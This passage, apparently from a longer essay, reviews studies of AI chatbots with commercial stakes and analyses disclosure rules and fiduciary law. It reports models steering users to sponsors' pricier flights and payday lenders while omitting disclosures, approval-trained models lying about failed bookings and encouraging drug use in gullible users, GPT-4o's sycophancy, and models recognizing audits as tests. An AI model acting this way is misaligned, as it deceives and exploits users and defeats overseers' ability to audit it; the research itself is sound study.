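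OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), which is based on a company announcement. The article also reports that ads are clearly labeled and that checks help keep them out of conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or on sensitive subjects. In September the company started testing "Sponsored Agents", which OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as business-sponsored chatbots that a user can talk to after clicking an ad. According to a Korean news report, *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026), OpenAI labels these chats as advertising and says it keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and from the user's earlier conversations.

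*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) recommends much the same division. A general assistant comparing several brands has no reason to favor one merchant's revenue, so a brand that wants to sell should use a separate, openly commercial agent. This keeps the stake away from the advisor, as at the cancer centers in Mitchell's study. However, OpenAI still earns more when people click on ads, and users cannot check whether this affects the answers.

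Some deployers can't separate the two so easily, because the recommendation is what they sell. Online travel agencies, for example, now use chatbots to recommend hotels and flights, and they earn commissions that vary by hotel and airline (Liu, 2026, *TourMart*).

### A flight at nearly twice the price

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as booking assistants for a travel site. The system prompt mentioned the site's sponsors and mildly encouraged the model to favor them. A user then asked for help choosing between two flights, and the sponsor's flight cost nearly twice as much as the other. The researchers signaled the user's wealth through details such as occupation.

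Most of the models usually recommended the sponsor's expensive flight, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time. The average across models was 64.1% for richer users and 48.6% for poorer ones. Even with poorer users, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 80% of the time and Qwen 3 Next 70%, and only Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus did so less than 30% of the time.

That a surgeon might hardly notice a few hundred dollars is a weak defense of the gap, because the surgeon got nothing for the money. Models also recommended the expensive flight to users who couldn't afford it. They did so 21.4% of the time on average when the user could afford only the cheaper flight, and 31.5% when the user could afford neither. Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning on, recommended the expensive flight to poorer users in 93% of trials. Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, lowered the rate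 for poorer users by 9 points and raised it for richer ones by 17.5.

Wu and colleagues also varied the site's commission and fitted a formula much like the earlier example of an advisor choosing between options A and B. The log-odds of recommending the sponsor's flight (the logarithm of the chance that the model recommends it divided by the chance that it does not) are

α − β × (extra price ÷ user's wealth) + γ × commission.

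Here α is the model's lean towards the sponsor before it considers either party's money, β is its sensitivity to the user's cost, and γ is its sensitivity to the site's income. Most models had a high α and responded to the user's wealth, but responded less consistently to the commission. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated this part with GPT-3.5. At a 1% commission, the model recommended the sponsor's flight to 15% of users who had $500 and 93% of users who had $200,000. For users with $50,000, increasing the commission from 1% to 20% raised the rate only from 78% to 82%.

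Halving the commission would have made little difference to GPT-3.5, which favored the sponsor because the prompt named one. A human advisor, in contrast, needs a big enough commission to give worse advice. Some models already favored the sponsor so often that a higher commission could barely increase the rate, so the test may understate how much the site's income influences them.

Instructing the model to serve only the customer lowered the rate in many models, though often not to zero. In GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, the instruction usually raised the rate, often above 90%. A deployer that wrote a duty of loyalty into its system prompt would still have to test whether the model followed it.

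### Hidden sponsors and payday loans

In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight from an airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsor's more expensive flight in up to 94% of trials, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so nearly every time. The models misled users by what they emphasized and left out, though Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight. Across all models, replies that mentioned the sponsor's flight left out its price 21% of the time and the sponsorship 65% of the time.

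The table covers five models with reasoning on. The first two columns give the rates for poorer and richer users, in that order, and count only replies that mentioned the sponsor's flight. The last column comes from a separate experiment on loans.

| Model | Described the sponsor's flight more favorably | Left out the sponsorship | Recommended a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 93%, 97% | 38%, 35% | at least 60% |
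| Qwen 3 Next | 55%, 77% | 61%, 76% | at least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 18%, 43% | 84%, 81% | at least 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3%, 34% | 74%, 65% | at least 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% | 1% |

Because the researchers assigned the sponsors at random, an honest assistant would have described the sponsor's flight more favorably at most half the time. Claude 4.5 Opus never described it more favorably, but it also never mentioned the sponsorship. A rule that only required disclosure would rank Grok 4.1 Fast above Claude 4.5 Opus, although Grok's advice was far worse for the user.

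In the loan experiment, a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. The prompt limited this to cases where "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit". That condition is close to a best-interest standard, but most models recommended the lenders anyway. With little or no reasoning, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 Next recommended them every time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did, so a model given a sponsor's instructions can still refuse the harmful ones.

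The models behaved better when they could do the job themselves. All of them solved a math problem when a user asked for help, even though they had been told to promote paid study services. Some then added an advertisement (47% of the time for Grok 4.1 Fast, 25% for Claude 4.5 Opus), but GPT-5.1 never did.

### Asking for a table first

Maier and colleagues reran the experiments on ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In their version the user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the options cost $500 to $700 or $1,200 to $1,500. The ten open-weight models recommended the sponsor's flight 46.9% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 17% to 81%. All ten did so more often for richer users.

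The models promoted payday lenders even more often. The open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. But the researchers counted these replies by searching for phrases such as "payday loan", so a warning against payday loans would also count. They checked 30 replies by hand and put the overcount below 2%. That sample is too small to support the figure, because the true overcount could be about 10% even if all 30 replies were counted correctly. An overcount of that size would still leave the rate above 85%.

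They also tested what users could do for themselves. Each request in the table is a sentence or so that the user adds to the question about flights.

| Added request | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel advisor | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
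| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

Telling GPT-4o in the system prompt to serve only the customer cut its rate from 45% to 26%, but the user's request for a table cut it to zero. The study's title overstates the table's effect, however, because the same request also told the model to choose the cheapest flight, and that instruction alone worked nearly as well in the open-weight models.

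A comparison table works for flights because the user knows what makes one flight better than another. The owner of a broken-down car may not know which repair it needs. If they asked a chatbot to list the possible repairs and pick the cheapest, they would end up with an adjustment even when the car needed a new engine. Maier and colleagues concede that a comparison table would not protect the borrower in the loan experiment, who cannot shop around.

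These percentages are less exact than they look, because another language model usually classifies each reply. On the same set of replies, the share recommending the sponsor's flight was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on which model graded them. The share that concealed the sponsorship was 33% with one grader and 5% with another. In an early attempt at the replication, the grader ran out of room to answer, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%. A regulator who audited chatbots this way could clear or condemn a company because of a setting in the grading software. The effect of asking for a table hardly changed with the grader.

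### Newer models and stakes that nobody mentions

Developers have since replaced the leading models in both studies, so the rates describe an earlier generation of models. Newer tests are smaller and measure other things.

Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, used GPT-6 Sol to study an assistant that asks the customer one question. A separate program, which has no information about the sponsor, then picks between two products. Suppose the sponsor's headphones are more comfortable, the rival's are better in the way the shopper cares about most, and the batteries are similar. If the assistant asks only whether comfort matters more than battery life, a truthful answer will lead to the wrong pair. When the prompt said only that the platform benefited from one product and told the model to stay helpful, no choices changed in 40 test cases. When the prompt told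 the model to avoid asking about the rival's strength, the sponsor's share of choices rose from 40% to 70%. The first result is encouraging, but the shoppers were simulated and asking a fair question may be easier than making a fair recommendation, so it does not show how GPT-6 Sol would handle the two flights.

An advisor can also favor someone without being instructed to. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models, most of them older, whether a fictional company should cut spending on research or marketing. A cut would let the company meet a profit target it was about to miss by $30,000, which would save its chief executive's $250,000 bonus. Two sentences in the system prompt determined whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. All the models had instructions to be objective.

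Models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget when the bonus was at risk, compared with 4.3% for models that reported to the auditor. That difference is only borderline significant, though it is clearer when So and Imas combine the auditor and board groups. In a follow-up with four models, the extra cut was 12.2% when the bonus belonged to the model's supervisor and 4.2% when it belonged to another executive. Three of the eight models showed no significant lean towards the bonus. Generic disclosures of the conflict did not eliminate the effect. A rule that covered only sponsors and commissions would miss this kind of stake, because nobody is paying for the recommendation.

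### Labels on a persuasive salesman

A "sponsored" tag suits a ranked list, where a traveler can see ten hotels and discount the tagged one. A chatbot may reduce the ten to a sentence of advice, which Liu argues leaves no place for the tag. Liu compared a message from a chatbot that knew about the commissions with a plain factual description of the same trip, much like the A/B test the SEC had suggested. The chatbot's message led to about 8 more acceptances per 100 from one simulated traveler and 3 or 4 more from another. Both travelers were small language models, and Liu used only cases where the traveler was close to undecided.

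In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of about 5,500, believing they could keep it. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a reader choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some readers used an ordinary search page. The others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with varying instructions.

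| What the reader used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

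The warning and labels lowered the share of readers choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. They may still have helped, since the margin of error runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1, and the two groups took part about two weeks apart. But even a 12-point fall would leave nearly half of readers choosing a sponsored book. Keeping the promotion out of the model's words, as in the second row, made a difference of 34 points. This supports the way OpenAI says it has arranged its ads, but not the Sponsored Agents, which exist to talk about the sponsor's products.

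The chatbots persuaded readers partly by underselling the books without sponsors. They added caveats to these or described them in a flat line or two, while descriptions of sponsored books ran about 67 words longer. These habits were better predictors than praise of whether a reader chose a sponsored book. The labels did not change how the chatbot argued, except that it occasionally tried to present the sponsorship as a sign of quality. By contrast, the advisors in the coin-jar experiment exaggerated more when they had to disclose their conflict of interest.

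It is harder to say whether readers lost anything. The sponsored book came from the same short list of good matches for the reader's request as the other books, so it was rarely a bad choice. Readers could also swap their book for $1, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as the others. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group, and it fell just as much among readers who had already seen the labels. The study only involved books, so no reader stood to lose as much as someone who pays an extra $700 for a flight.

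### Showing people the instructions

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, but it does not prescribe a particular design for the disclosure. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether this knowledge protects people from persuasion, and compared it with a fuller disclosure.

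In one experiment, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot working for a campaign that supported the policy. The chatbot was instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence and not to reveal that aim. One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a card with the EU's "AI-generated" label before the conversation and a banner during it. The third saw the same label on a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its aim. All participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

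Support rose by 12.6 points without the AI label and by 13.1 points with it. The study was large enough to rule out an effect of more than about 4 points from the label. Afterwards, 98% of people remembered the label, but they learned nothing new from it, since nearly everyone in the group without a label also knew they had been talking to an AI.

Among people who had read the chatbot's instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points. They also argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They wrote slightly more messages than the group without a disclosure, rather than avoiding the chatbot, but they thought worse of the campaign and favored stronger penalties for it. That gives a deployer a reason to change its instructions before it has to publish them. Doctors who gave up free lunches when their names were about to appear on a public list may have reasoned similarly.

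### Why one disclosure worked better than the other

The two experiments tested different disclosures, so their results can't be compared directly as a failure and a success for disclosure. Salvi and colleagues told readers which books the chatbot would promote, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told people how the chatbot would do the promoting. A reader who sees "Sponsored" next to a novel can discount the praise for it, but the label gives her no reason to suspect that the dull description of the next one is part of the sales pitch.

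The fuller card also revealed that the chatbot had instructions to hide its aim. Evidence of deceit is more damning than evidence of a stake, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. If a travel site's prompt contained only "favor our partner airlines", publishing it would embarrass the site less and might protect customers less.

The subject probably mattered too. Most adults have heard arguments about public policy from several sides, but a reader looking for a new thriller may know only what the chatbot tells her about the books, so she has nothing to argue back with. She also has less reason to resist, because a sponsored thriller can be as good as any other. The politics experiment offers only limited support for this explanation, since the fuller disclosure worked about equally well on people who started out for and against the policy.

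Some of the difference may come from what the researchers measured. Suppose a reader would rate two books at 5 out of 10, and the chatbot's praise raises the sponsored one to 8. If a warning halves that effect, she rates the book at 6.5 and still chooses it. Her rating would show the warning's effect, but a count of choices would not. But a rating is easier to adjust than a purchase, and people who have just read that a chatbot is trying to manipulate them may not want to report that it worked.

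Publishing a chatbot's instructions is practical because the deployer's system prompt is already in writing, unlike a broker's motives. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may stop paying attention to such disclosures once they become familiar, and that deployers may misreport their aims, so they want the disclosures to be binding and open to audit. An audit of the prompt would reveal an instruction to favor an airline, but not a bias toward the airline that the model had learned in training.

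## Chatbots trained on approval and sales: a stake that nobody wrote down

When a developer chooses to reward a model for what users do after getting its advice, the model can learn a bias that nobody intended, even without a sponsor or an instruction to favor anything.

### A back-pain chatbot with nothing to sell

Suppose a chatbot can recommend either exercises or painkillers for back pain. Exercises would cure 60 out of 100 users within three months, and painkillers would cure 40. The developer asks users after a week whether the advice worked and rewards the model for each yes. By then, 70 out of 100 users taking painkillers feel better, compared with 30 out of 100 doing exercises. Training therefore teaches the model to recommend painkillers.

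Asking users after three months would help, but only if everyone answers. Suppose all 100 users who were told to exercise answer, and 60 report success. Of the 100 who were told to take painkillers, the 40 who were helped all reply, but 50 of the other 60 have given up on the chatbot and never do. Successes then make up 80% of the 50 painkiller reports, so if the reward is the share of good reports, recommending painkillers again earns more. A model that knows something about each user can also learn which users give good reports, and for what kind of advice.

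The developer in this example asked users whether the advice worked and rewarded the model when they said yes. This looks like concern for the user, and nobody in the example profits from painkillers.

### A minority of users who could be swayed

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model is trained on users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that already had safety training. Other models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers then trained the model on these ratings and repeated the process.

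In one setting, the user asked for a booking and the booking tool failed out of the user's sight. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In therapy-like conversations, users wanted support for habits such as drug use and rewarded the model for giving it. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds.

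Few people would reward a therapist for encouraging their drug use, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a group in which only 2% of users would do so. The model learned to encourage those users' drug use while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions of those users had included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the hints were removed.

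Training on approval can teach a model to encourage a bad habit even when only a small minority of users can be swayed. Suppose 2% of users are swayable, and encouraging the habit raises approval among them from 30% to 90% but lowers it among everyone else from 80% to 20%. If the model encouraged everyone, overall approval would fall from 79% to about 21%. If it can tell the groups apart and encourages only the swayable users, overall approval rises to about 80%. The gain is tiny, but approval among other users doesn't fall, so training keeps pushing the model towards this behaviour.

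Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) mostly missed the change. When 2% of users could be swayed, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful replies. Using another model to discard harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the lying, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

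Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. When the reply was harmful, the reasoning almost always justified it as good for the user, even if that required misreading the user's situation. This resembles the sincere bias of the advisors Gneezy and colleagues studied, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

Williams and colleagues admit that some of their simulated users behaved implausibly. In one setting, users who took up a harmful habit such as smoking had a good experience and rated the chatbot higher afterwards. The models are also old, though larger ones from another family, Gemma-2, behaved similarly. The 2% result makes realism less important, because the effect requires only that a few real users reward bad advice and that the model can recognize them.

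### Competing for sales, votes and attention

A model that writes sales pitches has to beat rival pitches as well as please customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to compete this way. A model wrote competing pitches for each of 1,024 electronics products, using descriptions from Amazon. Twenty simulated customers chose between the pitches, and training reinforced the one most of them preferred. A second version also trained the model to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou did the same with election messages and with social media posts about news articles. They then used GPT-4o to look for harmful content in messages about products, candidates and articles not used in training.

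The table gives the share of messages with each problem, before and after the version of training that used customers' comments.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
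| Encouragement of unsafe behavior in social media posts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

The training made Llama better at selling. Its new pitches beat its old ones in about 56% of the simulated contests, and human readers preferred the new ones in 520 of 925 comparisons.

The evidence on deception in sales is weaker than the study's summary implies. The summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The 14% is also a relative increase, from about 23 misleading pitches to 27 among 1,024 test products, which could easily be due to chance. Qwen's false posts about the news rose much more, from about 17 to 49, while Llama's fell from about 80 to 57. Nine of the ten rates in the table rose, which is better evidence of a general tendency than any single figure, but training a model to win customers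 does not always make it less honest.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update on April 28. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

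A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. It also suspects that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse. In the first statement, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, the company says it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

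Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

This is OpenAI's own early explanation. The update combined several changes, so it is unclear from the episode how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Still, the episode shows that a developer can create a stake and learn about it only after release. The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it measured much the same approval that the new reward had encouraged.

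### Training on purchases and on delayed results

*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes training a shopping assistant on real customers' conversations with assistants already in use. The first stage of training keeps only the conversations that ended in a purchase. The new model receives the customer's profile and the available products, writes a reply and ranks its recommendations. The item the customer bought determines the reward. The paper treats a purchase as direct evidence that the assistant satisfied the customer's needs.

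A purchase is better evidence of what a customer wanted than a thumbs-up, since the customer spent money. But this first stage includes only customers who bought something, so the model gets no examples of good advice that ended without a sale. The customers had also heard from an earlier assistant before they bought. If that assistant pushed expensive headphones, the records would make it look as if customers wanted expensive headphones, and the new model would learn to recommend them too.

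Rewarding later consequences could correct some of this, as it would for the back-pain chatbot. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) applies this approach to models that run simulated small businesses, where a decision about stock may pay off only weeks later. The researchers reset a business to a particular morning between day 60 and day 85 and had the model continue from there four times. All four attempts started with the same history and faced the same random events, so any difference in how much money they ended with came from the model's decisions. The researchers used four businesses for training and a fifth for development, and kept a sixth sealed for the final test.

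This works because the researchers can replay the business. The developer of an AI financial adviser can't replay the same client's next twenty years four times, with Fund A in some runs and Fund B in others. The developer would have to compare different clients and wait years for the results, so it is tempting to use purchases and ratings instead.

### A stake that the developer cannot describe

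The doctor in *Moore* knew about his research plans, so the court could require him to reveal them. The developer of an outcome-trained advisor knows what it rewarded but may not know what the model learned from the reward, and a company that only licenses the model knows even less. OpenAI could have announced in April 2025 that it was training on thumbs-up ratings, but it did not yet know that the update flattered people.

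Asking the model is unlikely to solve this. The models trained by Williams and colleagues usually defended their harmful replies as harmless when asked about them later. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between answers and actions in a much stronger model. In a July 2026 security test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In simulated repeats, it often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. If a model's answers about its own actions are this unreliable, a chatbot's assurance that it has no bias is weak evidence.

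Better measurement could give developers something to disclose. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a joint project with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to calculate which training pressures make a trait more common. A developer might use it to check whether rewarding purchases made its adviser more likely to recommend Fund B. But the developer would first have to think of that trait and measure it, and the paper says that discussion of how traits spread still relies mostly on qualitative arguments.

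To give informed consent, a user needs to know how the training affects the advice as well as how the model was trained. Someone who is thinking of leaving her job could read and understand the true statement "We rewarded this model for answers that users liked" and still not know whether the reward makes the model more likely to recommend leaving, or by how much. Suppose the developer trained two versions of the model, one with the reward and one without, and asked both the same 1,000 questions about leaving a job. If the first recommended leaving in 35% of cases and the second in 20%, the developer could disclose those figures and the user could take the difference into account when deciding how far to rely on the advice.

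Even that figure could mislead the people most at risk. If training reverses the advice for 2% of users and no one else, the average changes by at most two percentage points. A disclosure based on the average would reassure the users whose advice was reversed. Publishing separate figures for different kinds of users would help only if the developer knew which differences mattered. Users who depend heavily on the chatbot may also be the least likely to act on a warning.

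### Audits of models that suspect a test

An audit doesn't require anyone to know about the stake beforehand. Mullainathan and colleagues sent actors to financial advisers and found a bias that the advisers may not have noticed. But the advisers thought the actors were clients, whereas an AI model may recognize that it is being tested.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how this affected Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's misconduct rate on the company's existing tests fell unexpectedly to 0%, because it had become much better at recognizing tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. When researchers partly suppressed a pattern in its internal activity associated with recognizing a test, the rate rose to about 8%.

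Suspicion of this kind has since become more common in Anthropic's models. The company reports how often a model appears to treat an audit as a test and to let that shape a significant choice. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each audit conversation, and a judge scores the evidence. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the figure was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. The article criticizes Anthropic for saying little about how this changes the model's behavior, either in direction or in size. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether the 43% makes a good audit result slightly doubtful or nearly worthless.

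Concern about monitoring extends beyond one company. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

Advice may be easier to audit than the misconduct in these tests, because a test question about two similar funds looks like thousands of genuine questions, while a staged opportunity for blackmail does not. A model may also show a preference for Fund B openly if nothing in its training marked that preference as wrong. The standard tests missed the problem in Williams and colleagues' model because they did not include the kind of user it had learned to exploit, and the model showed no sign of having recognized the tests.

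An auditor could therefore start with real conversations and change one detail at a time, such as who sells the fund or how dependent the user seems. Williams and colleagues recommend checking conversations like those used in training, because a general test may miss the behavior. Usually only the developer has such conversations, so an outside auditor would need access to private exchanges about people's health and money. Järviniemi and colleagues say testers should count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation. Likewise, an auditor of financial advice should not excuse a bad recommendation just because the model's reasoning treated the client as fictional.

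### What it costs to stop rewarding users' reactions

A developer can remove the stake by making the model's reward independent of what users choose, so that the model gets no reward for swaying them. For example, doctors could grade the back-pain advice before any user sees it, or another model could grade it against medical guidelines.

The developer would lose a useful source of information. Users' ratings are free, as Williams and colleagues note, while expert graders have to be paid. OpenAI still regards the ratings as valuable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users also know things that graders don't, such as whether they could follow the instructions or whether the exercises hurt.

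Graders, too, can misjudge advice that is hard to check. If the doctors wrongly believe that painkillers work best, they will reward the wrong recommendation, and they won't see any outcome that reveals the mistake. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on paid raters' feedback led models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions. Paid graders are still harder to exploit than users in one respect, because the model generally has no information about who will grade it and so cannot target the most gullible.

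Developers could keep training on some outcomes but measure them better. In the back-pain example, waiting three months and counting every missing report as a failure gives exercises a score of 60 and painkillers 40, so training would favor the better treatment. But this makes training slower and penalizes advice when users recover but forget to report it. Developers could also leave bad ratings out of the reward and use them only to alert human reviewers, who would look for the cause.

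A developer that removes user ratings from the reward still favors approval if it uses those ratings to choose which model to release. Suppose it trains ten versions on experts' grades and releases the one that users like best. If one version happens to be more flattering, the developer will probably choose it, even though none was trained on approval. OpenAI selected for approval in the same way when it released the GPT-4o update partly because users liked it. This added to any effect of the new reward.

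### Whether training can instill loyalty

A developer could try to train a model to put the user first despite the stake, instead of removing it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for optimism. The researchers tested older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

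The most efficient training data showed the model advising users on their own ethical problems, with careful answers based on Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. This training reduced misconduct to about 1%. Examples resembling the tests needed 28 times as much data for the same result. The model also did better in a broader audit. The misconduct rate was 19% when Claude did not first rewrite each answer to fit the constitution.

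In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each problem already had a public test, so the agents knew what they were trying to fix. A developer who doesn't know that its model favors Fund B can't target that bias in training.

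Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, is less optimistic. *Interpretability team priorities update* says that such training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, where training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests produced good scores on those tests but little improvement in broader audits. Lindsey's observation makes it risky to assume that a model trained to be loyal in conversations about careers will also be loyal when it recommends a fund.

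A bigger problem is that loyalty training may have to counteract the reward that created the stake. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived later reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior and so supported those improvements. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from exploiting its reward when training encourages that. Williams and colleagues did combine safety examples with a reward for users' approval, and the reward had the stronger effect. Their examples were older and did not teach the reasons for good behavior as thoroughly, so Kutasov and colleagues' newer methods might do better. To find out, a developer could train two copies of an adviser on sales, add loyalty training to one, and count how often each copy tells a customer to buy nothing.

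## Proposals to make AI companies fiduciaries, and the law that applies without them

American law does not generally require a developer to run that comparison, or to retrain an adviser that turns out never to recommend buying nothing. Some legal scholars want to close this gap by making AI companies fiduciaries of their users. Most of them are concerned with conflicts of interest from sponsors, commissions and the sale of personal data, so whether a proposal would also cover a bias learned in training depends on its wording.

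### Information fiduciaries and the shareholder objection

More than a decade ago, the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed treating online platforms as "information fiduciaries". Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, explains that platforms would have had to act in users' best interests and keep their data secure, under constraints similar to those on doctors and lawyers. Users give platforms a great deal of information but can't see how platforms use it, much as patients can't check a diagnosis.

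Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and David Pozen objected that a company cannot be loyal to two groups whose interests conflict. A company's directors already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders. If the company makes money by holding users' attention and selling it to advertisers, its shareholders profit from conduct that a duty to users would forbid.

Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, reply that directors serve shareholders only within the law, so a duty to users would be one more legal limit on what they may do. They add that breaking the law also hurts shareholders, through fines and lost goodwill. This second argument depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a travel company earns $10 million by steering users to its partners' hotels, and the fine is $100 million. If regulators catch one scheme in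 twenty, the expected fine is $5 million, and steering is still profitable. The first argument holds whatever the odds, because directors may not break the law even when that is profitable.

Hospitals and financial firms already owe duties to patients or clients as well as to shareholders, so a company can owe both. But a doctor can give up a consulting fee and still practice medicine, whereas a platform funded entirely by targeted advertising would have to change its business to remove the conflict. Khan and Pozen's objection is weaker against a chatbot that users pay for.

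In the 2026 article *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks argues that the original proposal failed because platforms were a poor fit for fiduciary law. They lacked a defined purpose, and users did not delegate much to them or become vulnerable by trusting them. Someone scrolling through a news feed, for example, hasn't asked for anything in particular. But companies now market AI systems as advisors and therapists, and a person who asks a chatbot whether to leave her job has a purpose and may well follow the answer.

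Marks would have courts examine how a company markets and designs its system, how the system presents itself, and how users rely on it. A chatbot's statements to a user could create a fiduciary duty, but the deployer would bear that duty and could not disclaim it in standard terms of service. The duty would forbid kickbacks and the exploitation of emotional reliance. The ban on exploiting emotional reliance could cover a chatbot like the one Williams and colleagues trained on approval, which encouraged drug use although nobody was paying for that. However, the deployer may not have trained the model.

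### Putting the duty on developers and deployers

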